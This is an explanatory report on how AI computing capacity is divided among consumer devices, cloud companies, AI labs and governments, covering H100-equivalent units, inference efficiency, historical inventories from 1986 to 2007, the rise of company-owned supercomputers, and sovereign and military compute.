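# How AI compute is divided among consumer devices, large data centers and governments

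## What AI compute is and how its distribution is measured

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Much of it consists of AI chips, which are data center processors for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's data center GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. Billions of phones, laptops and home computers can also run AI models, though each is far weaker than an AI chip. How this capacity is divided among cloud companies, AI developers, governments and individuals affects who can build the most capable systems and how many copies of such a system one person, company or state can run at once.

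### Training, inference and the holders of compute

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training finds good values for them. The developer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, normally one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

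Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but the developer does this only once per model. Inference uses chips every time a user asks a question or an AI agent takes a step, so inference capacity limits how many agents can work at once. Many AI chips can do both, and a company that controls its chips can switch them between training and inference.

Most AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the largest data center operators: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the hyperscalers collectively rent chips to customers, supply their own AI labs and run products such as search and ad recommendation. It is unclear which of these uses takes the most chips. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are younger, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Both hyperscalers and neoclouds rent chips to frontier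 labs, which develop the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, while Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips.

Governments own some large machines, such as the supercomputers at US national laboratories. They also support computing projects meant to serve national interests, which Nvidia calls sovereign AI. Companies seem to own most of these projects, so a large sovereign AI budget is weak evidence that a government owns a lot of compute. The "China" category in Epoch AI's ownership figures covers chips sold to companies based in China, whatever their relation to the government. Individuals own the phones and PCs but hardly any AI chips.

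### Operations, precision and memory

Manufacturers rate a processor by the maximum number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures operations on numbers with a movable decimal point. Phone and PC makers usually quote TOPS, trillions of operations per second, for chips that work mainly on whole numbers. A teraFLOP/s is also a trillion operations per second.

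A chip's speed rating means little without the precision, which is the number of bits used to represent each number. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that, as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and a chip rated at 4 bits can look twice as fast as the same chip rated at 8. Some advertised ratings are doubled again on the assumption that many of the model's numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. "Dense" ratings don't include this second doubling.

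Memory capacity determines which models fit on a chip. The Nvidia H100, a data center GPU from 2022 that has become the usual yardstick, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits (one byte) each needs 70 gigabytes, so it fits on one H100 with a little room left over. At 16 bits per weight, it needs 140 gigabytes and does not fit.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from its memory. The H100's bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. AI chips reach such speeds with high-bandwidth memory, which is also their most expensive component. Bandwidth largely determines how fast a language model can answer a single user, and phones and PCs have much less.

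### The H100-equivalent

The usual unit for adding up different AI chips is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's rating as 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits. To convert a number of chips to H100e, multiply it by the chip's dense 8-bit rating and divide by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rating.

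The same division works for consumer hardware. A laptop with a 40-TOPS processor has about 0.02 H100e (40 ÷ 1,979). The table converts several processors this way, using Epoch AI's figures for the data center chips.

| Processor | Peak 8-bit rate (H100 = 1) | Number that makes one million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 (per GPU) | 2.53 | about 395,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | about 2.3 | about 435,000 |
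| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | about 1.5 million |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 (China) | 0.26 | about 3.9 million |
| 40-TOPS phone or PC processor | 0.02 | about 49 million |

Measured in H100e, 49 million such laptops equal a million H100s, but they could not do the same work because they have slower memory and only home internet connections between them. The unit doesn't reflect either difference. It also doesn't reflect some differences among data center chips. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100e because it has the same arithmetic rating as the H100, although it has 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth.

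### Owning, using, hosting and directing

A claim that a company or country "has" a certain amount of compute can mean that it owns the chips, uses them, hosts them on its territory, or can legally direct their use. Published figures often mix these meanings.

Epoch AI keeps separate datasets on who owns AI chips, who uses them and how they move across borders. If OpenAI rents a chip from Microsoft in Iowa, the chip appears under Microsoft in the ownership data, under OpenAI in the user data and under the United States in the cross-border data. None of the three datasets covers who has legal authority over the chips.

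Suppose a cloud company based in Singapore owns an Nvidia chip, installs it in Malaysia and rents it to an AI developer in China. The rental contract lets the developer choose which programs run, within limits the cloud company sets. Malaysian law applies to the building and the people who work there. The United States can restrict the arrangement through export controls because the chip is an American product, even though it has never been in the United States.

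When Epoch AI published its estimate of chips smuggled into China, US rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, subject to sanctions screening and limits on what they used the chips for. The rules have kept changing. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported in December that Washington had begun to tighten its restrictions and that more legislation was coming. A new restriction on renting can end a user's access to a chip overnight without changing the chip's owner or location.

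The user of AI chips can also change without the chips being moved. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data center near Memphis, Tennessee, and its AI lab used the chips there until May 2026. SpaceX then agreed to rent the entire site to Anthropic. By Epoch AI's count, the use of about 280,000 H100e passed from one frontier lab to a competitor, while SpaceX's total as an owner stayed the same.

The boundaries of each category are unclear. A technology company may own a data center jointly with outside investors, or pledge it as collateral for a loan. Epoch AI informally assigns these data centers to the company that controls them, and advises against reading its figures as a statement of financial assets.

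"Use" is harder to define. When Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for its own customers, OpenAI may be unable to move the chips involved to research. It is debatable whether those chips count as OpenAI's compute, and the choice can shift the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10% to 25%. Location is the easiest of the four to observe, but it is a poor guide to who benefits because, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), many AI supercomputers are available remotely through cloud services.

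### Sold, operating and busy chips

Most estimates of total global AI compute start from sales. Nvidia and other vendors record revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data center, where technicians install, connect and power them. CoreWeave used to take about three months to install servers but had cut that to weeks by late 2025. Industry-wide problems can lengthen the delay, as in early 2025, when overheating racks held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months. Chips also stay in warehouses where the grid cannot supply enough electricity.

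Even a short delay in installing chips matters when the stock is growing fast. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that rated AI compute worldwide grew about 2.6-fold in a year. If every chip took three months to install, only about 79% of a stock growing at that pace would be operational at any moment, because the rest would have been bought in the previous three months. Epoch AI similarly estimates that about 74% of the AI chips Meta owned were running at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 62% to 91%.

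When Epoch AI describes compute as "used" by a lab, it means that the lab has the capacity available. It does not model how much of the time the chips are working, so its figures on use measure access to compute. The gap between available capacity and actual use is probably widest for consumer devices. A phone's AI processor is idle for most of the day, but a total based on device sales counts it at its full rating.

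### Why peak ratings are a poor guide to useful work

Even a busy chip usually runs well below its rated speed, because it can do arithmetic much faster than it can read data from memory. An H100 can perform about 590 dense 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. To produce one token for one user with a simple language model, the chip has to read each weight once, which is one byte at 8 bits, and do only one multiplication and one addition with it, so its arithmetic units are idle almost all of that time.

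*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* considers a larger case, a 1.6-terabyte model spread over 20 H100s. For each token, the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds and reading the weights takes about 27, so the chips work at roughly 0.2% of their peak. The paper uses a higher peak rating for the H100 than its dense rating. Using the dense rating gives about 0.3%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

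The remedy is batching, or serving many requests at once so that they share each reading of the weights. With 100 requests in the batch, the chip does 200 operations per byte instead of two. On these figures, an H100 needs about 300 simultaneous requests before arithmetic becomes the limit. This estimate leaves out the extra memory that each conversation takes up, which matters a good deal in practice. A cloud company with millions of customers has enough requests to fill such batches all day, unlike one person asking one question.

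In November 2026 MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf hardware tests, published measurements of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a system of 72 GPUs. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) relays them second-hand. The system produced 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 requests at once, while the same class of system produced 804 with five. Total output was 61 times higher with the larger batch, though the peak rating was the same. However, each request ran more slowly, receiving only 32 tokens per second in the larger batch compared with 161 in the smaller one.

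Software and the arrangement of chips also affect how much work the same chips can do. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, Nvidia reported that software improvements raised throughput on one model to 2.7 times its earlier level within six months, on the same hardware. In one Nvidia design, one group of GPUs handles the part of inference that needs the most arithmetic, and another handles the part that needs the most memory. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* cites this design as a way to get more work out of chips whose ratings stay the same.

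These effects can distort comparisons between countries and between years. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China by rated operations, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that the ratings "may not reflect real-world performance". *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) attempts a better measure, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. H100e remains the unit for most published totals, largely because ratings are available for nearly every chip. It is best treated as a measure of installed hardware, with a separate estimate of what that hardware can do.

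### Where the numbers come from

Few owners publish an inventory of their chips, so researchers piece the totals together from indirect evidence.

Vendor revenue is the main source for estimates of AI compute. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue from AI hardware by estimated prices. This method gave about 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, while a statement by Nvidia's chief executive implied 3 million. Capital spending shows how much a company invests in equipment and buildings, but it does not separate AI chips from other investments. Analysts can convert disclosed power capacity, such as the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025, into a number of chips if they know how much electricity each chip and its server draw. Customs records show which countries import AI hardware, but they are unreliable for smuggled goods. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses trade data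 of this kind. Epoch AI follows large data centers through satellite images and building permits, which show construction and likely power capacity but not whose programs are running inside. For phones and PCs, analysts multiply device shipments by processor ratings and assume how long people keep their devices.

Researchers can check some of these methods against each other. Epoch AI reached nearly the same figure for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 from the company's power capacity as from its spending on cloud services. No such check exists for comparing data centers with consumer hardware. Epoch AI's sales figures leave out gaming GPUs and other consumer chips, so comparing the two requires combining separate counts that rest on different assumptions.

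## 1986 to 2018: from personal computers to data centers

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) measured household devices and large computers in the same unit, instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers. The paper estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007. Nearly all of this capacity was in PCs, game consoles and phones, with about 3% in servers and supercomputers.

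### The inventory of 1986 to 2007

In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, Hilbert and López (2012) explain that they multiplied the number of devices of each type in use by the performance of one device, then added up the results. "General-purpose" covers machines whose users decide what to run: PCs, consoles, phones, servers, mainframes, supercomputers and pocket calculators. For the computing part of the inventory, they drew on about 300 sources, including supercomputer rankings and collections of old speed tests.

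The 2011 paper also has totals for earlier years. Leitl (2011) reproduced the paper's text in *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight*, a post to a mailing list about computer clusters.

| Year | Instructions per second | Share of capacity by device |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10^14 | Pocket calculators 41% |
| 1993 | 4.4 × 10^15 | PCs, servers and mainframes drove the growth |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10^17 | PCs 86% |
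| 2007 | 6.4 × 10^18 | PCs 66%, game consoles 25%, phones and handheld organizers 6%, servers and mainframes 3%, supercomputers 0.3% |

Totals of this kind can mislead. Hundreds of millions of calculators could together perform more instructions per second than the world's mainframes, but they could not have run an airline's booking system.

Capacity grew about 21,000-fold in 21 years, or 61% a year. The 58% usually quoted from the paper is the growth per person. Most of the increase came from faster machines. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by more...*, found that the number of general-purpose devices grew about 8% a year and their average performance 49%. Capacity growth was fastest between 1993 and 2000, at 82% a year, and slowed to 56% over the next seven years.

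Hilbert and López considered their computing figures less solid than those for storage and communication because there is no generally accepted measure of a computer's performance. They used instructions per second because the statistics they could find were in that unit.

Hilbert and López also made a less complete count of chips that do one job inside another device, such as the controller in a microwave oven. Graphics processors (GPUs) dominated this group by 2007. They could perform about 1.8 × 10^20 instructions per second, nearly 30 times the capacity of all general-purpose computers combined. The ratio is uncertain because it is hard to convert a GPU's performance into instructions per second. Hilbert and López kept GPUs separate because users could not choose what GPUs computed, but this was already changing. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers run other calculations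 on its graphics cards.

### Mostly idle machines

Hilbert and López estimated that people used only 6% to 9% of the installed capacity, based on the hours that users reported spending on each kind of device. Servers and supercomputers made up a larger share of used capacity than of installed capacity, because they run for more of the day.

| Device class, 2007 | Share of installed capacity | Share after adjusting for hours of use |
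|---|---|---|
| PCs | 66% | 52% |
| Game consoles | 25% | 20% |
| Phones and handheld organizers | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | about 0% |

These figures imply that the average PC was used for one to two hours a day. Those hours overstate how much of its capacity was used, because a PC needs only a fraction of its processor to show a web page. Naik (2014), in research notes for the AI safety organization MIRI, cites a much lower estimate by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that home computers used 0.1% to 1% of their capacity.

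Households therefore had most of the world's general-purpose capacity, but no one could direct much of it at a single problem. The best attempts relied on volunteers. Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins fold, sent small pieces of the work to volunteers' home computers and collected the results. According to Naik, it reached 18 petaFLOP/s (18,000 teraFLOP/s), a little over half the speed of China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. This worked because each home computer could finish its piece without exchanging data with the others. Naik also thought that running every computer at full speed would use a prohibitive amount of energy.

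### Renting computers by the hour

Cloud computing made better use of hardware by sharing it among customers. Hilbert and López estimated that company servers were in use about a third of the time, several times as much as PCs. A cloud company can keep its servers in use more of the time by giving a machine to another customer as soon as the first has finished.

Amazon began renting out storage and computing in 2006. By 2014, Dropbox, Reddit and even Netflix, a competitor of Amazon's, depended on its machines. Customers could also rent many machines at once for a short time. In November 2013, Cycle Computing used Amazon's cloud to search through 205,000 chemical compounds. The rented machines had a combined peak of about 1.1 petaFLOP/s, and the job took 18 hours and cost $33,000.

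The companies' own share of the world's computing still seemed small. Naik guessed that Google had about 100 petaFLOP/s, or 0.01% to 0.1% of all general-purpose computation. The same notes also give a range of 0.1% to 3% of the world's computation, so these estimates are reliable only to about an order of magnitude. But Google could assign its machines to one task whenever it wanted, which no one could do with a comparable number of home PCs.

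### From gaming cards to the TPU

People also began using graphics cards (GPUs) to train neural networks. Training consists mostly of multiplying large arrays of numbers, and a GPU can do many of these multiplications at once because its designers built it to compute many pixels at once.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that cost about $500 each at launch and could fit together in one home PC. In that year's ImageNet competition, the correct category was missing from AlexNet's top five predictions for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The result persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks.

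Google designed its own AI chip, the TPU, and was using it in its data centers by 2015. The first version could only run trained models. The second, in 2017, could also train them, and Google connected 256 of these chips into a single machine called a pod. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) lists the second version at 45 teraFLOP/s per chip, which makes about 11.5 petaFLOP/s for a pod. The third version reached 123 teraFLOP/s per chip and the fourth 275. Customers could rent TPUs through Google's cloud but could not buy them.

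In 2017 Nvidia also separated its data center products from its gaming cards. It launched the V100, a data center GPU with special circuits for neural networks, and late that year it changed the software license for its gaming cards to prohibit most use in data centers. Companies equipping data centers with Nvidia GPUs now had a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to buy the more expensive kind. The first phones with dedicated AI processors appeared in the same year. Governments still owned the fastest individual supercomputers, such as Summit in the United States.

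### Why training pulled compute together

AlexNet illustrates why developers could not simply train on the idle GPUs in people's homes. Suppose two households had each owned one of the two GPUs used to train it, along with a full copy of the network. In each training step, each GPU would process half of a batch of images and calculate how to adjust the network's weights. The households would then have to combine their adjustments before the next step, or the two copies would no longer match.

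AlexNet has about 60 million weights. At 32 bits (four bytes) each, one set of adjustments to them takes up 240 megabytes. Two graphics cards in the same PC can exchange that much data in a few hundredths of a second, but a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second needs 96 seconds to send it. Training went through 1.2 million images about 90 times in batches of 128, or roughly 840,000 steps of about 0.6 seconds each. Uploading for 96 seconds after every step would have lengthened training from six days to more than two and a half years.

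Larger models make the problem worse, because when a network does not fit in one chip's memory, the developer has to split it across several chips, which then exchange intermediate results during every step as well as at the end. AlexNet was an early case. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the network on each and let the cards communicate only at certain layers.

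Distance adds a delay that a faster connection cannot remove. Naik notes that a signal needs at least a microsecond to cross 300 meters and 7.6 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to New York and back. Thousands of chips working in step also have to wait for the slowest one, so one laptop that loses Wi-Fi could hold up all the others.

Developers can reduce the traffic by compressing the adjustments or by letting each machine take many steps before sending them. Distance therefore makes training slower and more expensive, but not impossible. The cheapest solution during these years was to put the chips in one building and connect them with very fast links, which favored companies that could afford the building.

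In *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power*, a report from the consulting firm BCG's think tank, Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024) argue that training needs hardware in a single data center, while inference can be spread over several and will increasingly run on laptops and phones. They are right that a device can answer its user without contacting a distant chip, provided the model fits on the device. But batching requests still gives data centers a cost advantage, so inference may not move to consumer devices.

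### Later attempts at a world total

No one has repeated the full inventory of computing since 2007. Later researchers have estimated the total using shortcuts, and their estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

| Estimate | Date it describes | What it counts | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert and López | 2007 | General-purpose computers | 6.4 × 10^18 |
| Hilbert and López | 2007 | The same, plus GPUs and other single-purpose chips | about 2 × 10^20 |
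| Naik | Early 2014 | All computers running at full capacity | 10^22 to 10^24 |
| AI Impacts (2016) | End of 2015 | All computing hardware | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 |
| AI Impacts | Early 2023 | GPUs and TPUs only | 4 × 10^21 |

Naik started from the 2007 inventory and its growth rates. Single-purpose chips, which made up 97% of the 2007 total, had been growing 86% a year. Seven more years at that rate would have multiplied the total by 77, to about 1.5 × 10^22, near the bottom of Naik's range.

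AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, objected that the world could not have paid for so much hardware. It put the cheapest computing at about $3 per gigaFLOP/s (a thousandth of a teraFLOP/s) and assumed that hardware lasts three years. At that price, even Naik's lower figure would have cost $10 trillion a year, about 13% of world output. AI Impacts instead divided the world's spending on hardware in 2015, between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion, by the same price. After multiplying by three for the hardware's lifespan and allowing for several possible errors, it estimated the world's computing power at 7.5 × 10^19 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. It then raised the lower bound to 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, because the world was unlikely to have less computing power than in 2007.

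The revised range implied growth of only 0% to 25% a year after 2007. In a blog post about the estimate, Grace (2016) pointed out that one would have expected close to 86%, since the fast-growing single-purpose chips already made up most of the total.

The price of $3 may explain part of the gap, since AlexNet's gaming cards cost roughly a tenth as much in 2010, about $0.32 per gigaFLOP/s of rated speed. At that price, Naik's lower figure would have cost a little over 1% of world output a year, which is not absurd. AI Impacts has since marked its page as out of date. Naik's range still looks too high, because the group's later estimate for GPUs and TPUs is below the low end of that range, even though the estimate is for a date nine years later.

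That later estimate also starts from spending, but only on GPUs. AI Impacts multiplied each year's sales by 32-bit performance per dollar, then subtracted the chips that had probably failed, assuming an average life of six years. The plausible range is 1.4 × 10^21 to 7.8 × 10^21. The sales figures come from consulting firms that do not publish their methods. They appear to include the graphics processors inside laptops and phones, so the total mixes consumer devices with data centers. TPUs, the only part certain to be in data centers, made up less than 1% of the total.

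An informal online estimate from about 2021 was based on shipments instead. It assumed sales of 12 million graphics cards a year at 20 teraFLOP/s each, with five years of sales still in use, which gives 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The same calculation for Arm chips, the low-power processors found in phones and many smaller devices, gives 1.35 × 10^21 FLOP/s, from 27 billion chips a year at 10 gigaFLOP/s each. This suggests that small devices could rival all graphics cards in theoretical computing power. But the comparison depends heavily on the 10 gigaFLOP/s figure, which is a guess at the average for chips ranging from simple controllers to fast phone processors.

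Azhar and colleagues estimated that the world's supply of computing grew about 60% a year between 1971 and 2023, almost the same as the 61% that Hilbert and López found for 1986 to 2007. They counted mainframes and minicomputers in 1971 and PCs, mobile devices and servers in 2023, then multiplied the number of each by its average performance. Because the estimate uses only those two years, and a boom followed by a slowdown could produce the same average as steady growth, it doesn't show whether growth slowed after 2007.

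## 2019 to 2026: governments lose their lead and build again

In June 2019 the most powerful known AI supercomputer was Summit, which the US Energy Department ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 it was Colossus, a company-owned machine in Memphis with more than 50 times Summit's performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, tracks this change using a dataset of about 500 machines.

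| Date | Leading known machine | Owner | AI chips | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | Size in H100s (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 28,000 | $200 million | 3,500 |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese state center | 108,000 | unknown | 6,000 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 38,000 | $600 million | 14,600 |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | Meta | 25,000 | $900 million | 24,600 |
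| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | $7 billion | 200,000 |

The last column compares 16-bit speeds, unlike the usual H100e, which compares 8-bit speeds.

From 2019 to March 2025, the performance of the leading company-owned machines grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of the leading government and university machines grew 1.9-fold. At these rates, the gap widens about eightfold in six years. El Capitan, a US government machine in California, was the largest known public-sector machine and had 22% of Colossus's performance. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grew 2.7-fold a year for companies and 1.8-fold for the public sector.

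Governments still bought machines, but only a few at a time, mainly for science, and their budgets grew slowly. Companies had found that AI models could earn money, and a large technology company might build dozens of machines. They needed some to train the next model and many more to serve users of the current one.

Academic researchers fell behind as a result. They can rent chips from cloud companies, but universities usually can't afford more than a few thousand, even for a short time. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that the shortage of AI chips is making this worse and wants Congress to spend much more on the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to compute.

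### How the dataset was built and what it misses

The researchers counted a machine if its AI chips were on one campus and it began operating with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading machine at the time. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering 12 days at a time from January 2019 to March 2025, and also searched country by country. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages. This gave about 2,500 possible machines, which they checked by hand.

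They added machines from the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, and from reports of large training runs. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China. The paper withholds how they searched, because some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports later lost their content or began to carry malware.

In this sample, companies owned just under 40% of total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest belongs to mixed projects, including private ones that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

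However, the sample covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and coverage varies widely between owners. It includes about 43% of the H100s that Meta reportedly owned, 5% of Google's H100s and none of Apple's. It also includes less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Governments usually announce their machines, while cloud companies have little to gain from publishing the size of every cluster.

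The shift toward companies is too large to be explained by which machines the search happened to find, and the growth rates of the largest machines also support it. The public share in 2025 is much less certain. Governments and universities owned 15% of the sample, or about 160,000 of a little over one million H100e. If the researchers found every public machine, and the world had five to ten times the sample's capacity, the public share was only 1.5% to 3%. It was 15% only if the search missed public and private machines equally often, which is unlikely.

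The same bias affects the 2019 figure. Google already had many TPUs by then, but the sample includes almost none of them, so companies may have owned more AI compute than governments even at the start. The clearest loss for governments is that they no longer own the largest known machine.

### Public machines, running and planned

Governments have since ordered much larger systems. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced two, Equinox and Solstice, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox is to have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Solstice 100,000. The table separates machines that are running from those only announced. Dates for the announced machines are targets, and large computing projects often run late.

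| Machine or program | Size | Approximate H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, US | about 44,000 AMD chips | 44,000 | Running since 2024 |
| JUPITER, Germany and the EU | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | 24,000 | Running since 2025 |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 Nvidia H200s | 6,100 | Running since January 2025 |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | 5,400 | Running since July 2025 |
| Equinox, US | 10,000 Blackwell GPUs | 23,000 to 25,000 | Announced, with a target of early 2026 |
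| Solstice, US | 100,000 Blackwell GPUs | 230,000 to 250,000 | Announced |
| EU AI gigafactories | up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each | about 230,000 per site, if the chips are B200s | Planned |
| FugakuNEXT, Japan | not fixed | unknown | Planned for about 2030 |

The four running machines in the table total about 80,000 H100e. Adding other large public machines, such as Aurora and Frontier in the United States and Alps in Switzerland, might double that.

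Epoch AI counts 131,072 Nvidia B200s, a common Blackwell model, as about 300,000 H100e, or 2.3 H100e per chip. At that rate, Solstice is about 230,000 H100e. With the slightly faster GB200, it would be about 250,000.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that some 60 of the largest sites had about 12 million H100e in July 2026, roughly 27% of all deployed AI compute. This implies a world total of about 44 million H100e. Solstice would be 0.5% to 0.6% of that total, and the four running machines together are about 0.2%.

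If the stock grew 2.6-fold over the previous year, the world added an average of about 74,000 H100e a day. Solstice, the largest machine in the table, has about as much compute as the world added in three days at that rate. It is smaller than Colossus 1, a data center Anthropic rents from SpaceX. Solstice may not be entirely public, because the Energy Department described both Argonne machines as partnerships that draw on industry investment.

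Europe's plans also mix public and private money. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five AI gigafactories, which are large data centers for training AI models. It expects companies to pay for much of the construction. Five sites with 100,000 B200s each would have about 1.1 million H100e. That is more than ten times the capacity of the machines in the table that are already running, but only about 2.6% of the July 2026 world stock, which will have grown a lot by the time the sites open.

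Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol and plans to expand its public research compute twentyfold by 2030. In Japan, a public research institute owns ABCI 3.0, and the economy ministry subsidizes AI data centers owned by companies such as SoftBank and Sakura Internet.

India relies mainly on subsidies. By late 2025, its IndiaAI Mission had secured about 38,000 GPUs, owned by private cloud companies, for startups and researchers to rent at reduced prices. This lets India support many users without building its own data centers, but it would have to keep paying to maintain their access.

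### Sovereign AI is mostly company-owned

Epoch AI estimates that sovereign AI projects outside the United States made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies appear to own most of this hardware, so the figure overlaps with sales to neoclouds and other private buyers.

In the largest planned projects, government and private compute are hard to separate. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI is to use it. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which plans to start with 18,000 Nvidia GB300s. In France, a planned one-gigawatt campus has backing from the French and Emirati governments and is meant to serve the French AI developer Mistral. In 2025, Epoch AI listed these projects as planned and roughly estimated their final size.

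| Planned project | Power | Estimated date | Estimated H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, India | 1 gigawatt | 2027 | 1.1 million |
| Fluidstack campus, France | 1 gigawatt | 2028 | 1.3 million |
| Stargate UAE, second phase | 1 gigawatt | 2029 | 2.5 million |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia, second phase | 0.5 gigawatts | 2030 | 1.5 million |
| DataVolt at Neom, Saudi Arabia, second phase | 1.5 gigawatts | 2031 | 5.1 million |

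These figures are guesses based mainly on power. One gigawatt yields more than twice as much compute in the 2029 estimate as in the 2027 one, because the later estimate assumes more efficient chips. The dates are uncertain too. Stargate UAE's 200-megawatt first phase was due in 2026, and Epoch AI's date for the DataVolt site is a rough guess.

A Gulf government may benefit considerably from such a project without owning any chips. It can tax the site, reserve part of the capacity, or ask the developer to serve local customers first. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes Gulf states as courting AI developers. But the chips are American products, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that the United States could cut off the supply if foreign projects threatened its lead.

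### Military and classified computing

El Capitan, the largest public AI supercomputer, mainly runs simulations of nuclear weapons so that the United States can maintain them without test explosions. Most of this work is classified.

The US government rents a great deal of computing from companies for other military and intelligence work. The CIA signed a cloud contract with Amazon in 2013, and Amazon and Microsoft now run separate data centers for secret and top-secret work. In December 2022 the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a shared cloud program worth up to $9 billion. The contract values and site names don't show how many AI chips are involved.

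In July 2025 the Defense Department also awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At $2 an hour per H100, $200 million would rent about 11,000 of them for a year. Each contract probably pays for far fewer, since it also covers staff and software and may not reach the $200 million limit.

Rented government capacity could soon be much larger than Solstice. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US agencies, including classified work, and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI's estimates for planned sites with GB200s imply 1.1 to 1.3 million H100e per gigawatt. If Amazon used all the added power for such chips, the new capacity would be around 1.5 million H100e, about six times Solstice. Amazon would own the chips, so a count of government-owned machines would exclude them.

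### Why estimates of national shares differ

The United States has most of the world's AI compute by every available estimate. Published estimates of China's share range from just over 5% to 15% because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer dataset, March 2025 | Large machines, by location, at 16 bits | 75% | 15% |
| Import-based estimate, October 2026 | AI chips that ended up in the country since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | 72% | about 10% |
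| Ownership estimate, end of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies made or bought legally | not comparable | just over 5% |

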